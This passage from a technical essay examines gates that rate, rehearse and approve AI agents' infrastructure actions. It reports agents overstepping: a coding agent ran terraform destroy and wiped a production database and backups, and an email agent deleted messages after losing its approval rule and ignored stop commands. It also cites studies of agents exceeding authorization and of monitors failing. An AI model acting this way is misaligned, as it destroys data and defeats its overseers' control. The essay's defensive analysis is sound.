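A plan can also be wrong because the state file is wrong. A HashiCorp support page describes a run that failed halfway and left a working resource out of the state file. HashiCorp also describes a case where Terraform lacked permission to read existing resources and so proposed to create them. Tight permissions, usually a sensible precaution for agents, can therefore make a dry run misleading.

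DataTalks.Club, which runs online data courses, lost its course platform on 26 February 2026. Fortune attributed the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which caused the automation to misidentify what was real. *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, a fuller account by Alexey Grigorev, the engineer responsible, shows that the laptop setup was only part of the cause.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up another website with the Terraform files that already managed the platform. Claude had advised keeping the two separate, but sharing saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The state file was still on his old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and planned to create it all again. Grigorev thought the long list of new resources was odd and stopped the run, but it had already created some duplicates.

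The agent began to delete the duplicates. Meanwhile, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer, and without his noticing, the agent unpacked it and replaced the new state file with the old one. The agent then ran *terraform destroy*, which it judged a cleaner way to finish. The command deleted the real database, the network and the servers, along with the automatic backups. AWS found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored the database 24 hours after the deletion.

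The missing state file had made the first plan wrong, but by the time of the deletion the state file described the production system. A dry run of the destroy command would have listed the production database, and Grigorev would probably have recognised it, as he had noticed the odd list an hour earlier. But the command ran with automatic approval, so nobody reviewed a list. A gate that ran only saved and approved plans would have blocked the command. If the agent had saved a plan for removing the duplicates before the swap, Terraform should have rejected that plan too, because the old state file had a different lineage.

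### Checking a configuration mathematically

A dry run shows the result of one change, but a company may also want to know whether a rule, such as one blocking all traffic from the guest Wi-Fi to the payroll server, will hold in every case. An ordinary test tries some of the possible connections, while formal verification builds a mathematical model of the network and checks all of them at once.

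*Benchmarking LLM-Driven Network Configuration Repair* (2026) distinguishes data plane verification, which checks how the network forwards traffic, from control plane verification, which checks whether a configuration would produce the forwarding that the operators want. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey, describes tools for both. Batfish uses proposed configuration files to compute how a network would forward traffic, so engineers can explore a change before it reaches any device. VeriFlow acts as a gate between the control software and the devices, blocking unsafe rules before they get through.

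Similar methods work for access rights. AWS offers one check for whether a new version of an access policy permits anything the old version did not, and another for whether a policy can open a resource to the public. These checks suit agents well because a one-line edit to an access policy can expose a whole database.

A proof shows only that a change satisfies the rule somebody wrote. If an agent removes the billing job's access to customer records, the change passes a check that looks only for new access, but the invoices fail at the end of the month. The rules can also be wrong. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reviewed 458 scripts that check infrastructure files and corrected 117 that contained errors or were too strict. If a language model writes both the change and the check, both may contain the same misunderstanding. *NetConfArena* (2026), a test of agents that configure networks,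 reduces this risk by first running its checks on emulated devices, whose behaviour doesn't depend on the model's assumptions.

### GuardedAct

Running the action on a copy can reveal effects that nobody thought to write a rule about. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, built a gate on this idea called GuardedAct. It handles repairs to applications made of many small services:

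1. GuardedAct collects a diagnosis of the fault, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements such as response times and error rates.
2. A language model proposes a ranked list of repairs from a menu of five types.
3. A sandbox, which contains a simple stand-in for each service, replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the repair and simulates the next 60 seconds.
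4. The gate runs the repair or passes it to a person.

The simulation gives the reach of each repair. For every service within three steps of the target, GuardedAct multiplies the service's share of traffic, *w*, by the fraction of the simulated minute in which it is degraded, *p*, and adds up the results:

*B* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

A service counts as degraded if its slowest 1% of responses take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than 5 percentage points. The gate then combines reach with a reversibility score *r* between 0 and 1, which Cai and colleagues set for each type of repair using 30 past recoveries:

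confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*ₘₐₓ) × (1 − *r*)

*B*ₘₐₓ is the largest reach among the repairs proposed for the same incident. A repair runs automatically if its confidence is at least 0.6. Solving for *B* shows how far each type may reach:

| Repair | *r* | Runs automatically if its reach is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Roll back a configuration | 0.90 | Any reach |
| Limit the rate of requests | 0.45 | 73% of the largest |
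| Shift traffic elsewhere | 0.30 | 57% of the largest |
| Drain a service | 0.20 | 50% of the largest |
| Restart a service | 0.10 | 44% of the largest |

This rule is seriously flawed because it compares the repairs with one another and sets no limit on the damage. A restart with a reach of 0.8 runs automatically if another proposed repair has a reach of 2.0. If the restart is the only proposal, its confidence is 0.10 and it goes to a person, as would a restart with a reach of 0.01. A configuration rollback always runs, no matter how many services it would degrade in the simulation. A fixed cap on *B* would correct this.

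Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on a demonstration social network running on 30 Kubernetes pods, the small units in which Kubernetes runs programs. They introduced five faults, including an overloaded processor, a memory leak and an invalid setting, and repeated each 100 times. They compared GuardedAct with a model of roughly GPT-4's ability acting without checks, the same model choosing from the menu without a sandbox, and a fixed set of hand-written repairs.

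| | Model alone | Fixed repairs | Menu only | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within 5 minutes | 64% | 66% | 78% | 87.4% |
| Healthy services damaged | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Failed repairs successfully rolled back | 55% | 62% | 70% | 90% |
| Mean recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions passed to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

GuardedAct did much less damage than the model alone, but more than half of the improvement came from the menu, which needs no rehearsal. The recovery times also look implausibly short. GuardedAct took 8.8 seconds longer than the menu alone, and the sandbox accounts for 8.2 of those seconds, which leaves only 0.6 seconds for a person to review 35% of the actions.

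Cai and colleagues don't report how many of the actions that went to a person were safe, but their results at other thresholds suggest that many were. As they raised the threshold from 0.3 to 0.9, the share passed to a person rose from 5% to 80% and the harm rate fell from 12% to below 2%. Recovery also fell, from 94% to 65%, evidently because the gate was holding back many repairs that would have worked.

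Two other results are hard to reconcile. Removing the gate lowered recovery by 14 to 20 points, to roughly 70%, supposedly because risky repairs then went ahead. Yet at a threshold of 0.3, the gate stopped only 5% of actions and recovery was 94%. Letting through that last 5% shouldn't lower recovery by over 20 points. The results support trying repairs on a copy first, but they don't justify adopting the 0.6 threshold.

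### What a copy leaves out

GuardedAct's stand-ins only imitate services, using recent measurements. Fuller copies run the real software but still differ from the live system. They often lack its real data, such as the policy with blank fields that brought down Google Cloud in June 2025, and they rarely handle its full load. Copying all the customer data would help with the missing data, but customer data could then leak from the copies too.

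No copy can include outside parties, because a rehearsed payment mustn't charge a real card. Engineers replace them with mocks, programs that return plausible answers. *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that mocks generated from a service's technical specification return correctly formatted answers but don't model its business rules or keep track of earlier requests. Such a mock might accept the same refund twice. MIRAGE instead uses a language model to simulate the service.

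*Gecko* (2026) goes further and simulates an agent's tools, including the effects of its earlier calls, so the agent can test and correct a series of calls before using the real tools. The danger is that the simulating model falsely reports a success. The simulator in *Firefly* (2026) reuses recorded responses from real tools and returns an error when none fits. A gate should do the same, because a false success would look like evidence that the action is safe.

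OpenAI has tested how realistic simulated tools can be. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used records of about 120,000 sessions in which employees worked with OpenAI's coding agent. One model imitated the tools, and another tried to tell the real session from the simulated one. It took the simulation for the real one in only 11.6% of cases at first. The figure rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had

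- the original session
- a copy of the code from the same date, in which it could run commands
- a database of earlier tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services.

That is an impressive result, but a realistic answer can still be false. "No program uses this volume" looks equally convincing whether or not it is true. OpenAI built the simulation to estimate how often a new model misbehaves, and typical answers are enough for that. Gating an action requires the correct answer for one particular volume, which read-only access to the live system will often provide more reliably than a simulator.

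### Asking a model to predict the outcome

A language model can also predict an action's effects without a copy of the system. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a gate for agents that operate a computer through its screen. A model predicts the likely short-term and long-term results of each proposed action and checks them against written safety rules. For example, an agent might get a project running by upgrading the computer's built-in version of Python, but break other software that relied on the old version. If the model expects a violation, the agent gets an explanation and has to try something else. Chen and colleagues report safety scores of at least 97.6% on two benchmarks.

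*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported a broader test, with smaller and less consistent gains. It compared agents that had no predictions, agents that could ask for them, and agents whose actions had to pass a check based on them. In office-type tasks, the compulsory check raised the safety score of all four models, by 3 to 10 points out of 100. In simulated household tasks, it raised the share of tasks completed safely for one model and lowered it for the other three. The office tasks also used over six times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies pay for).

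Predictions helped little when agents could choose whether to request them. They lowered two models' safety scores on office tasks, and GPT-5.6 Terra never requested one in the household tasks. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) also found that agents with a simulator hesitated, over-analysed and misread its predictions. A gate should therefore run the rehearsal itself rather than leave the choice to the agent.

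The predictions themselves may not have produced the gains. When Zhao and colleagues replaced them with irrelevant text for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, its safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, while task completion fell by 10.5. Kang and colleagues similarly found that with POLAR, refusing nearly every change helped as much as searching for ways to undo it. Some of the benefit probably comes from interrupting the agent.

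Giving the agent actual results instead of predictions didn't improve safety either. When Zhao and colleagues ran each action in a sandbox and showed the agent the result, the safety score was 84.7, compared with 85.1 for predictions. Each check covered a single action, and the agent could still break a rule later. Rehearsing the whole plan would catch more of these violations. Cordon does this by checking a task's changes and messages together.

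### Why slow harm rarely shows

Rehearsals are much better at revealing immediate effects than slow ones. If the agent deletes orders-backup on a perfect copy of the company's systems, customers can still place orders and every health check passes. The harm appears only when somebody needs the backup, after the rehearsal has ended.

GuardedAct simulates 60 seconds. Under the earlier formula for observation windows, with the same exponential distribution, 86% of harmful actions would show their harm in that time if it took 30 seconds to appear on average, but only about 1 in 43,000 would if it took 30 days. A longer simulation helps only if it also contains whatever triggers the harm.

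Engineers can sometimes trigger a delayed effect during the rehearsal. For example, they can set the clock on a copy of the system to the end of the month and run the billing job, which reveals in minutes a fault that would otherwise take weeks to appear. Grigorev now has a program restore the course platform's backup to a new database every night and check that it can be read. A rehearsal that included this step would fail as soon as the agent deleted the backup. Engineers can only trigger events that they know about and can reproduce, which rules out a customer's decision to leave or a business partner's yearly audit.

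Predictions also get worse the further ahead a model has to predict, because each step builds on the one before. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it gets 5 steps right in 77% of cases and 20 steps in 36%. Zhao and colleagues tested predictions up to six actions ahead. Several models missed many more of the risky cases after the first action. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady because most actions are harmless, and a model can be right about those without detecting any risk. Six actions may take an agent less than a minute, so these tests are little evidence of how well models predict harm that takes a month to appear.

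For this reason, Chen and colleagues' SafePred predicts long-term effects directly from the current situation instead of simulating a long series of steps. For example, it can predict that deleting logs will make later audits impossible. This is closer to relying on known dangers than to rehearsing the action. It can work well for familiar mistakes, but a model is less likely to recognise a danger that depends on how a particular company works, and predicting an action's effects on the whole world is harder still. If a rehearsal shows no harm, a gate can lower its estimate of immediate harm, but it should not change its estimate of the detection delay unless the rehearsal included the event that would reveal the harm.

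## Combining the ratings into one approval rule

After rating an action's reach, reversibility and detection delay, and perhaps rehearsing the action, a gate must choose one of five responses: run the action, run it and watch the result, hold it until some event has passed, ask a person, or refuse. It should first check whether a safer version of the action would do the same job.

### The order of the checks

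1. The gate refuses any call that it doesn't recognise or whose reach it can't bound.
2. It looks for a way to reduce the call's reach or add an undo.
3. It rehearses the resulting call.
4. It chooses one of the five outcomes.

A refusal at the start needn't end the task, because the gate can return the reason and the agent can try again with named targets. This is better than asking a person to approve an unbounded call, because nobody can judge a request of unknown reach. If the gate refused the call because nobody has rated the tool, a person should rate it before any agent uses it.

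The gate can make some calls safer itself, for example by saving a copy first or sending deleted files to a recycle bin. Other changes affect the task, so the gate has to return the call to the agent with a suggestion, such as changing 1% of the accounts before the rest. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026), a framework for evaluating companies' agents, also lists narrowing an action as a possible outcome, along with holding, refusing and escalating it.

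The dry run comes after these changes so that it tests the revised call rather than the original. If the dry run shows that the action would affect more than the gate had estimated, the gate goes back to the first check.

### Why multiplying scores misleads

An approval rule that multiplies scores for reach, irreversibility and delay can treat a permanent loss the same as an easily corrected change. If each is scored from 1 to 5, deleting one customer's only backup scores 1 × 5 × 3 = 15, and a recoverable change to the wording of a page that everyone sees scores 5 × 1 × 3 = 15. The customer can never get the data back, whereas someone can correct the wording in a minute.

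Ties like this are common, because the 125 possible combinations produce only 30 different products. The product can also rank actions in the wrong order. A global, irreversible action whose harm shows immediately scores 5 × 5 × 1 = 25, less than an action rated 3 on every scale (3 × 3 × 3 = 27). The change that cost Cloudflare 28% of its traffic in December 2025 would have scored 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 out of 125. Adding the ratings instead of multiplying them doesn't solve the problem either, since the backup and the wording change both total 9.

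Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, explains that multiplying scores like these has no defined meaning because they only put things in order. If a reach of 1 means one customer and 5 means 10,000, the product treats a 10,000-fold difference as a fivefold one. Krisper also objects that easy detection lowers the product without reducing the hazard. Detecting an agent's action quickly is useful only if somebody can then stop or undo it.

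Car manufacturers used to rate each possible fault from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three scores. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, shows that a fault that can kill a customer (10 × 8 × 3) and a minor annoyance (3 × 8 × 10) can both score 240. In 2019 the American and German industry associations replaced the multiplication with a table of combinations that gives the most weight to severity.

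### Worst factor, table or expected loss

A worst-factor rule uses the highest of the three scores. It is simple and cautious, because a good rating can't offset a bad one and nobody has to agree on weights. POLAR similarly scores a sequence by its weakest step. But the backup and the wording change still tie, because each has at least one score of 5. The rule would also send people many actions that are bad in only one respect.

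A table of combinations can separate them, because its author chooses an outcome for each case. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2022) does something similar for security flaws, using a decision tree with five questions, such as whether attackers already exploit the flaw and how it could affect public well-being. The answers lead to one of four responses, from "Track" to "Act", without first being combined into a score.

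Tables also have serious weaknesses. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that typical tables of frequency and severity can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They give the same rating to very different risks, and when frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, they can do worse than chance. In an example Krisper repeats, a US military standard gives a lower rating to a leak of one ounce of fuel five times an hour than to a leak of ten pounds once a week, although the smaller leaks add up to 52.5 pounds a week. Agents are prone to the same pattern because they can repeat a small action thousands of times.

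Krisper would replace tables with estimates of actual loss, given as ranges. Expected loss works well when the amounts are known. Suppose an agent issues refunds of $40, each refund has a 1% chance of being wrong, and the company recovers half of the money it pays out by mistake. The expected loss is

0.01 × $40 × 0.5 = $0.20 per refund

If checking a batch costs $10 of somebody's time and catches every mistake, asking for approval is worthwhile for batches of more than 50 refunds. If the check catches only half of the mistakes, the break-even point rises to 100 refunds.

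Expected loss is much less helpful for a rare disaster. If deleting an encryption key could cost $10 million and the chance of a mistake is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected loss is between $1,000 and $100,000. It also doesn't show whether the company could survive losing $10 million.

The best compromise is probably a table whose boundaries are in real units, such as dollars or records, with expected loss used to set them where the figures are good enough. The table then only has to choose a response and doesn't have to rank every pair of risks. A simple version looks like this:

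| Recovery | Small reach | Wide reach, and a first stage would reveal the harm | Wide reach, and a first stage would not reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested undo that outlasts the detection delay | Run | Run and watch, in stages | Hold |
| Compensation at a known, limited cost | Run and watch, within a budget | Ask | Ask |
| No confirmed recovery | Ask | Ask, then run in stages | Refuse |

The three rows correspond roughly to R0–R1, R2 and R3–R4. Because harm can be delayed, an undo counts only if it is still available when the harm would show, and a first stage is useful only if the harm would show before the next stage starts.

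"Hold" means the gate pauses the change, either before it starts or after it has reached a small first group, until a named event has passed, such as the next billing run. If there is no such event, or the matter is urgent, a person has to decide. "Refuse" means the agent can't take the action even if someone clicks "approve". The company can still do it through its ordinary process for major changes.

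Asking about every small irreversible action, including every email, may be tolerable for a single agent, since only 0.8% of the calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible. A company that runs hundreds of agents will probably want to approve some types of action in advance, such as replies to customers who wrote first, with a limit on the total.

### Six actions

The scores below are in the order reach, irreversibility and delay. They are illustrative, and the outcomes depend on the assumptions explained afterwards.

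| Action | Product of scores | Worst factor | Outcome under the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart one server | 1 × 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 | Run |
| Refund 300 customers | 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 | 3 | Ask |
| Change a global flag | 5 × 1 × 1 = 5 | 5 | Run and watch, in stages |
| Drop a database column | 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 | 5 | Hide the column and hold, then ask |
| Email 50,000 people | 4 × 5 × 2 = 40 | 5 | Ask, then send in stages |
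| Delete an encryption key | 5 × 5 × 4 = 100 | 5 | Refuse |

The worst-factor rule gives the last four actions the same rating, although one takes seconds to reverse and another can permanently destroy data. Multiplying the ratings ranks the global flag below the refunds.

Restarting one server is safe if it stores no data itself and the other servers can carry its load. The gate checks that they have enough spare capacity, then runs the restart. If the server holds half-finished payments, there is no confirmed way to recover from the restart, so a person should decide whether to run it.

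The refunds come to $12,000, and the company could recover only part of a mistaken payment. The batch covers 300 customers, well above the break-even point of 50, so the gate requires a person to approve the list and the total. The agent can still pay ten customers first and check that the amounts are right.

A flag is a switch that turns a feature on or off. Flags are easy to switch back, so the gate turns a global flag change into a staged one, starting with 1% of users, and monitors for errors. If the flag system can't roll out changes gradually, as at Cloudflare in December 2025, the gate holds the change until somebody can stage or rehearse it. Switching the flag back also has to restore everything. If the feature writes records in a new format while it is on, turning it off won't convert them back.

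Dropping a column from a database removes one kind of information, such as customers' tax numbers, from every record. The harm may not show until the year-end accounts are prepared, when the backups may have expired. The gate can first require the agent to rename the column, so that any program that needs it fails while the data still exists. It then holds the deletion until the longest cycle that uses the data has passed, and requires a person's approval before the column is deleted.

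The email starts as a draft. Nobody can recall it once it is sent, but a broken link or a wrong name would probably bring complaints within hours. After a person approves the text and recipient list, the gate sends 500 copies and waits before sending the other 49,500. Sending in stages wouldn't catch a promised discount that the company can't afford, because the loss may not show for months, so the gate should block any email that promises one.

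The agent can't delete an encryption key under this rule. It can propose disabling the key, which is reversible and soon reveals most of the programs that still need it. Disabling a key may cause an immediate outage, so a person must approve that too.

### Google's levels and AWS's tiers

Google gives its agents for live systems different amounts of freedom, which Papapanagiotou and colleagues divide into five levels.

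| Level | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Monitors the system | Everything else |
| L1 | Also investigates and suggests a cause | Approve and carry out every action |
| L2 | Also carries out actions | Approve each plan first |
| L3 | Also approves its own actions in specific, well-defined cases | Handle new kinds of problem |
| L4 | Also plans and adapts a series of steps until the incident is over | Set the limits in advance |

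AI Operator, Google's agent for responding to alerts, works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. An agent starts at L2 and moves up only for particular kinds of incident, after sustained success on past cases that human experts have checked. A proposed fix counts as correct only if it matches the right one exactly, including the program and version to roll back, so "rollback" alone fails.

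AI Operator has to send each request through a separate gateway, the Actuation Agent, which offers a limited list of tools and turns the request into an exact plan. Before the plan runs, the gateway

- performs a dry run
- confirms that the action addresses an open incident
- checks for other actions in progress at the same time.

If an agent requests an L3 action but the gateway detects a high risk score or an unusual state in the live system, the gateway lowers the request to L2 and sends it to an engineer. Its central "Red Button" can pause all agents' actions or withdraw only their L3 permission. Withdrawing L3 permission still lets agents investigate and propose repairs during a large outage, when engineers may need the help most.

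The design is convincing, but Google gives little evidence of how well it works. AI Operator has handled thousands of incidents, but Google doesn't report how often it was right or how many of the downgraded requests were safe. The measured benefits come from tools that only help people investigate. One that suggests a likely cause, for example, cut the average time to limit an incident's harm by 10%.

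AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends a simpler, three-tier scheme. Low-risk, reversible actions run autonomously, medium-risk actions run while an operator is notified, and high-risk or irreversible actions need approval. A gateway enforces the tiers before the agent can act. Unanswered approval requests go to a second reviewer or fall back on a safe default, so the agent doesn't wait forever.

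AWS bases the tiers on impact and reversibility and leaves out delay. Deleting an old archive could therefore qualify for the autonomous tier because a recycle bin keeps it for 30 days, even if nobody would miss it for a year. Checking whether an action can still be undone by the time someone would notice its effects would close that gap.

### A gate that learns from past repairs

Dai and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. Their system tries to repair as many faults as possible while keeping harmful or failed repairs below a set share of its decisions. It works in four steps:

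1. For each possible repair, it estimates the blast radius, the chance that a rollback would fail, and its own uncertainty, which it measures by how much five separately trained models disagree.
2. It rejects any repair that exceeds the limit on even one of these. The limits vary with the situation.
3. It ranks the remaining repairs, partly by how well similar ones worked in past incidents.
4. It runs the best one, unless passing the case to a person looks more valuable.

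In one test, a fault cut off an application's payment service. The runbook, a fixed list of repairs, called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and affected six other services. The system rejected the restart because its irreversibility was 0.59, above the limit of 0.55. Instead, the system closed the service's connections gradually, and the fault was gone in 52 seconds.

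The full system also did better than the runbook across the whole test:

| Method | Faults repaired | Failed or harmful repairs | Passed to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| One combined risk score | 76.9% | 15.2% | 15.2% |
| Full system, usual setting | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |
| Full system, loosest setting | 76.8% | 16.2% | 18.4% |

Dai and colleagues attribute much of the gain to keeping the three risks separate, since combining them into one score raised the share of bad repairs by 36%. But the one-score version also passed far fewer cases to people. At its loosest setting, the full system passed on about as many cases as the one-score version and did no better. In another comparison, with about 34% of cases going to people, the full system made fewer bad repairs than two methods that use a single risk budget (11.4% against 13.8% and 14.5%). Those methods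 also differed from it in other ways, so the case for separate limits still rests mostly on the logical argument about ties.

The cap on bad repairs was 10% at the usual setting, but the actual share was 11.2%. The system learned from a simulated operator's decisions, not from real engineers' records. Its three risks don't include delay, and it judged each repair after only 60 seconds.

### How reliable operations agents are

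How often a gate should let an agent act alone also depends on how often the agent is right. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting agents in charge of running applications for 90 minutes while about 60 faults appeared, often six at a time. For each fault, an agent earned a third of the credit for linking it to the right alerts, a third for finding the cause, and a third for repairing it.

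The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It used fixed rules to group the alerts and called a language model only once per turn. A plain runbook with no language model came second, with 33.5. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in time.

These scores probably understate what current agents can do. Tian and colleagues used two relatively cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and limited them to $8 per run and 110 seconds per turn. Each fault also disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes. On an easier benchmark with one fault at a time, the best agents fix up to 78.5% of faults.

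The side effects are more relevant to a gate. With one common agent design, up to 34.9% of actions affected services outside the incident the agent was working on, while several other methods caused no such effects. One method left users 50% worse off than if it had done nothing. No agent attempted a forbidden operation, such as deleting the whole environment, and a policy layer outside the model checked every change. The harm came from permitted actions in the wrong place, so limits on forbidden operations were not enough to prevent it.

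### Why the rule has to run outside the model

The simplest way to apply an approval rule is to write it into the agent's instructions. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, did this in February 2026 with OpenClaw, an agent that manages email and calendars. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026), she told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and to wait for her approval before acting. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, reports that this had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails.

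Yue says the instruction got lost in compaction. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, and this summary apparently left out the rule. A test on a small inbox couldn't reveal the problem because it never filled the model's memory. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent also ignored repeated commands to stop. Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

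Both the rule and the stop command worked only if the model followed them. A gate would have kept the rule in its own settings, where compaction can't remove it, and refused the deletions whatever the model had in its memory. The gate would also have needed a stop control that works from a phone and cuts off the agent's access without going through the model.

An agent can also exceed its authority without losing an instruction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, collected 44 real cases and built 286 tasks from them. In one, a user lets the agent consult a forum about a programming error, but not post there. The test environment left both the permitted and the forbidden route open. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model and the software around it.

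More reasoning made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high). In matched tasks, ordinary pressures led agents to overstep more often (23.5%) than malicious instructions did (17.6%), so better defences against attackers would leave most of the problem in place. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs and the others in 21.6%, but this doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents chose when to ask.

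Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations known to lead agents to overstep, so the 19.2% figure isn't an estimate for everyday use. They also counted only the oversteps they had specified in advance, so they may have missed others. Still, agents overstepped with every combination of model and software tested, so an operator can't rely on instructions alone for actions that matter.

A gate based on reach, reversibility and delay would miss many of these cases too. In 36.6% of them, the overstep caused no direct harm. If an agent reads a private finance file it doesn't need, nothing changes and the action rates as R0. The gate therefore also needs a list of what each task permits, and should check it before rating the consequences.

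### Ratings that change with context

An action's blast radius depends on current conditions, so the gate has to rate the action just before it runs. For example, if another server fails after someone approves a restart, the approval should lapse.

Letting context tighten the rule automatically is safer than letting it loosen the rule. Google's gateway, for example, can reduce an agent's freedom within a single request but grants more only after a long record of success. An attacker or a confused agent then gains little by making conditions look normal.

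Dai and colleagues' system does loosen its rule in one respect, by sending fewer cases to the engineers on duty when they are busy. At a load of 0.8 on the paper's scale, it sent them 2.8% of decisions, compared with 7.2% for a version with a fixed threshold. This saves their attention for the hardest cases, and the limits on each risk still apply. But engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when a wrong repair can do the most damage, and Dai and colleagues don't report how many repairs went wrong at high load. When nobody is free to review a risky action, it is usually better to hold it unless the delay is causing serious harm.

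### Harmless steps that add up

A gate can apply the table correctly to every call and still allow a harmful result. Suppose an agent wants to reduce storage costs:

1. It shortens the retention of backups from 30 days to one. This is only a setting, and anyone can change it back.
2. It deletes an old volume, which a recycle bin keeps for 48 hours.
3. It empties the recycle bin, which the gate allows because the volume has a backup.

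The next day the last backup expires and the data is gone. Each step was reversible when the agent took it, but that depended on a safeguard that another step removed.

To prevent this, the gate has to record which undo method each rating relied on. When a later call would shorten or remove that method, the gate rates the earlier actions again as if the method were gone, and gives the new call the worst of the new ratings. Shortening backup retention would then be harmless in a new project with no recent deletions, but would need approval when other actions depend on the backups. Related calls also have to count as one action, or an agent could make 300 refunds of $40, each too small to need approval.

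Overstepping can develop in a similar way. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, built 648 tasks in which the result of a permitted step makes an unauthorised one look like the natural next move. For example, an agent drafting a follow-up email has the contact details it needs, but searches private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. In 25,207 runs with 13 models, the most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. In 86% of the tasks examined, at least one run completed the task without overstepping, so most of the overstepping was avoidable. The tasks deliberately offered a tempting shortcut, so the rates would presumably be lower in ordinary work.

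Cao and colleagues found that more capable models overstepped more, while Zhang and colleagues found no link between completing tasks and overstepping. The choice of models may explain the difference. Cao and colleagues included some that rarely got far enough to overstep, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which completed 27% of tasks and overstepped in 3% of runs. All four models that Zhang and colleagues tested completed most of their tasks.

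Most of the oversteps in Cao and colleagues' tests involved collecting too much data early in the task. A gate that reviews only actions that change something would allow all of this collection, and the harm might come several steps later, when the agent puts what it has read into an email. Checking the whole task before anything leaves the company, as Cordon does, can catch the leak. Limiting the agent's access to the records the task needs is simpler, because the gate then doesn't have to work out which individually harmless reads are dangerous in combination.

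## What human approval adds, and how it wears out

When designers send some of an agent's actions to a person for approval, they assume the person can judge them better than the gate can. Sometimes that is true, because people know things about an action that its ratings don't include. But people also get tired, and in recent experiments they missed most of the dangerous requests when these were scattered among many harmless ones.

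### What a person knows

A gate can count the records a deletion would remove and check for a backup, but it can't always determine whether anyone wanted the deletion. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives examples from the company's incident log. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent started deleting branches from the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. Either user could have clarified the request in seconds if asked.

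People also know about circumstances that no program records. They may know that the finance team is closing its books tonight, or that the instructions the agent found are two years old. Some decisions also belong to a particular person. An engineer on duty can confirm that a command is correct but can't agree to the loss of another team's data, so the gate has to send the request to the data's owner.

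Automatic checks are also bad at judging what the user intended. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier model allows or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of the user. Anthropic tested it on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user.

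### What the request should show

People can use this knowledge only if they understand what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code is in that script.

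Suppose an agent wants to delete the column of customers' tax numbers on 1 September, and the requester says the job can't wait for the year-end accounts. A useful request would look something like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| User's instruction | "Remove customer fields we no longer use" |
| Exact action and target | Delete the column tax_number from the production customer table |
| Reach | 48,000 customer records |
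| Undo path and expiry | Restore from last night's backup, which expires on 1 October |
| Expected time to visible harm | Up to four months, when the year-end accounts run |
| Rehearsal result | No errors in 14 days with the column hidden, but no year-end run in that time |

The fourth and fifth entries together show that the backup will expire three months before the harm appears. The reviewer can then keep a copy of the column until February and approve the deletion. A prompt with only the command would not have shown the problem.

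AWS recommends that an approval request also include the agent's reasoning. This is risky because an agent that has misunderstood its task can give a persuasive reason for the wrong action. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from its classifier for this reason. A human reviewer may need the explanation to understand an unusual request, but the facts should come from the gate's own records, with the agent's explanation labelled and placed below them.

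Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the content of a request matters. They divided 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different kind of prompt, and gave every volunteer 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, a user lets the agent send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks to send it to the auditor.

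| The prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
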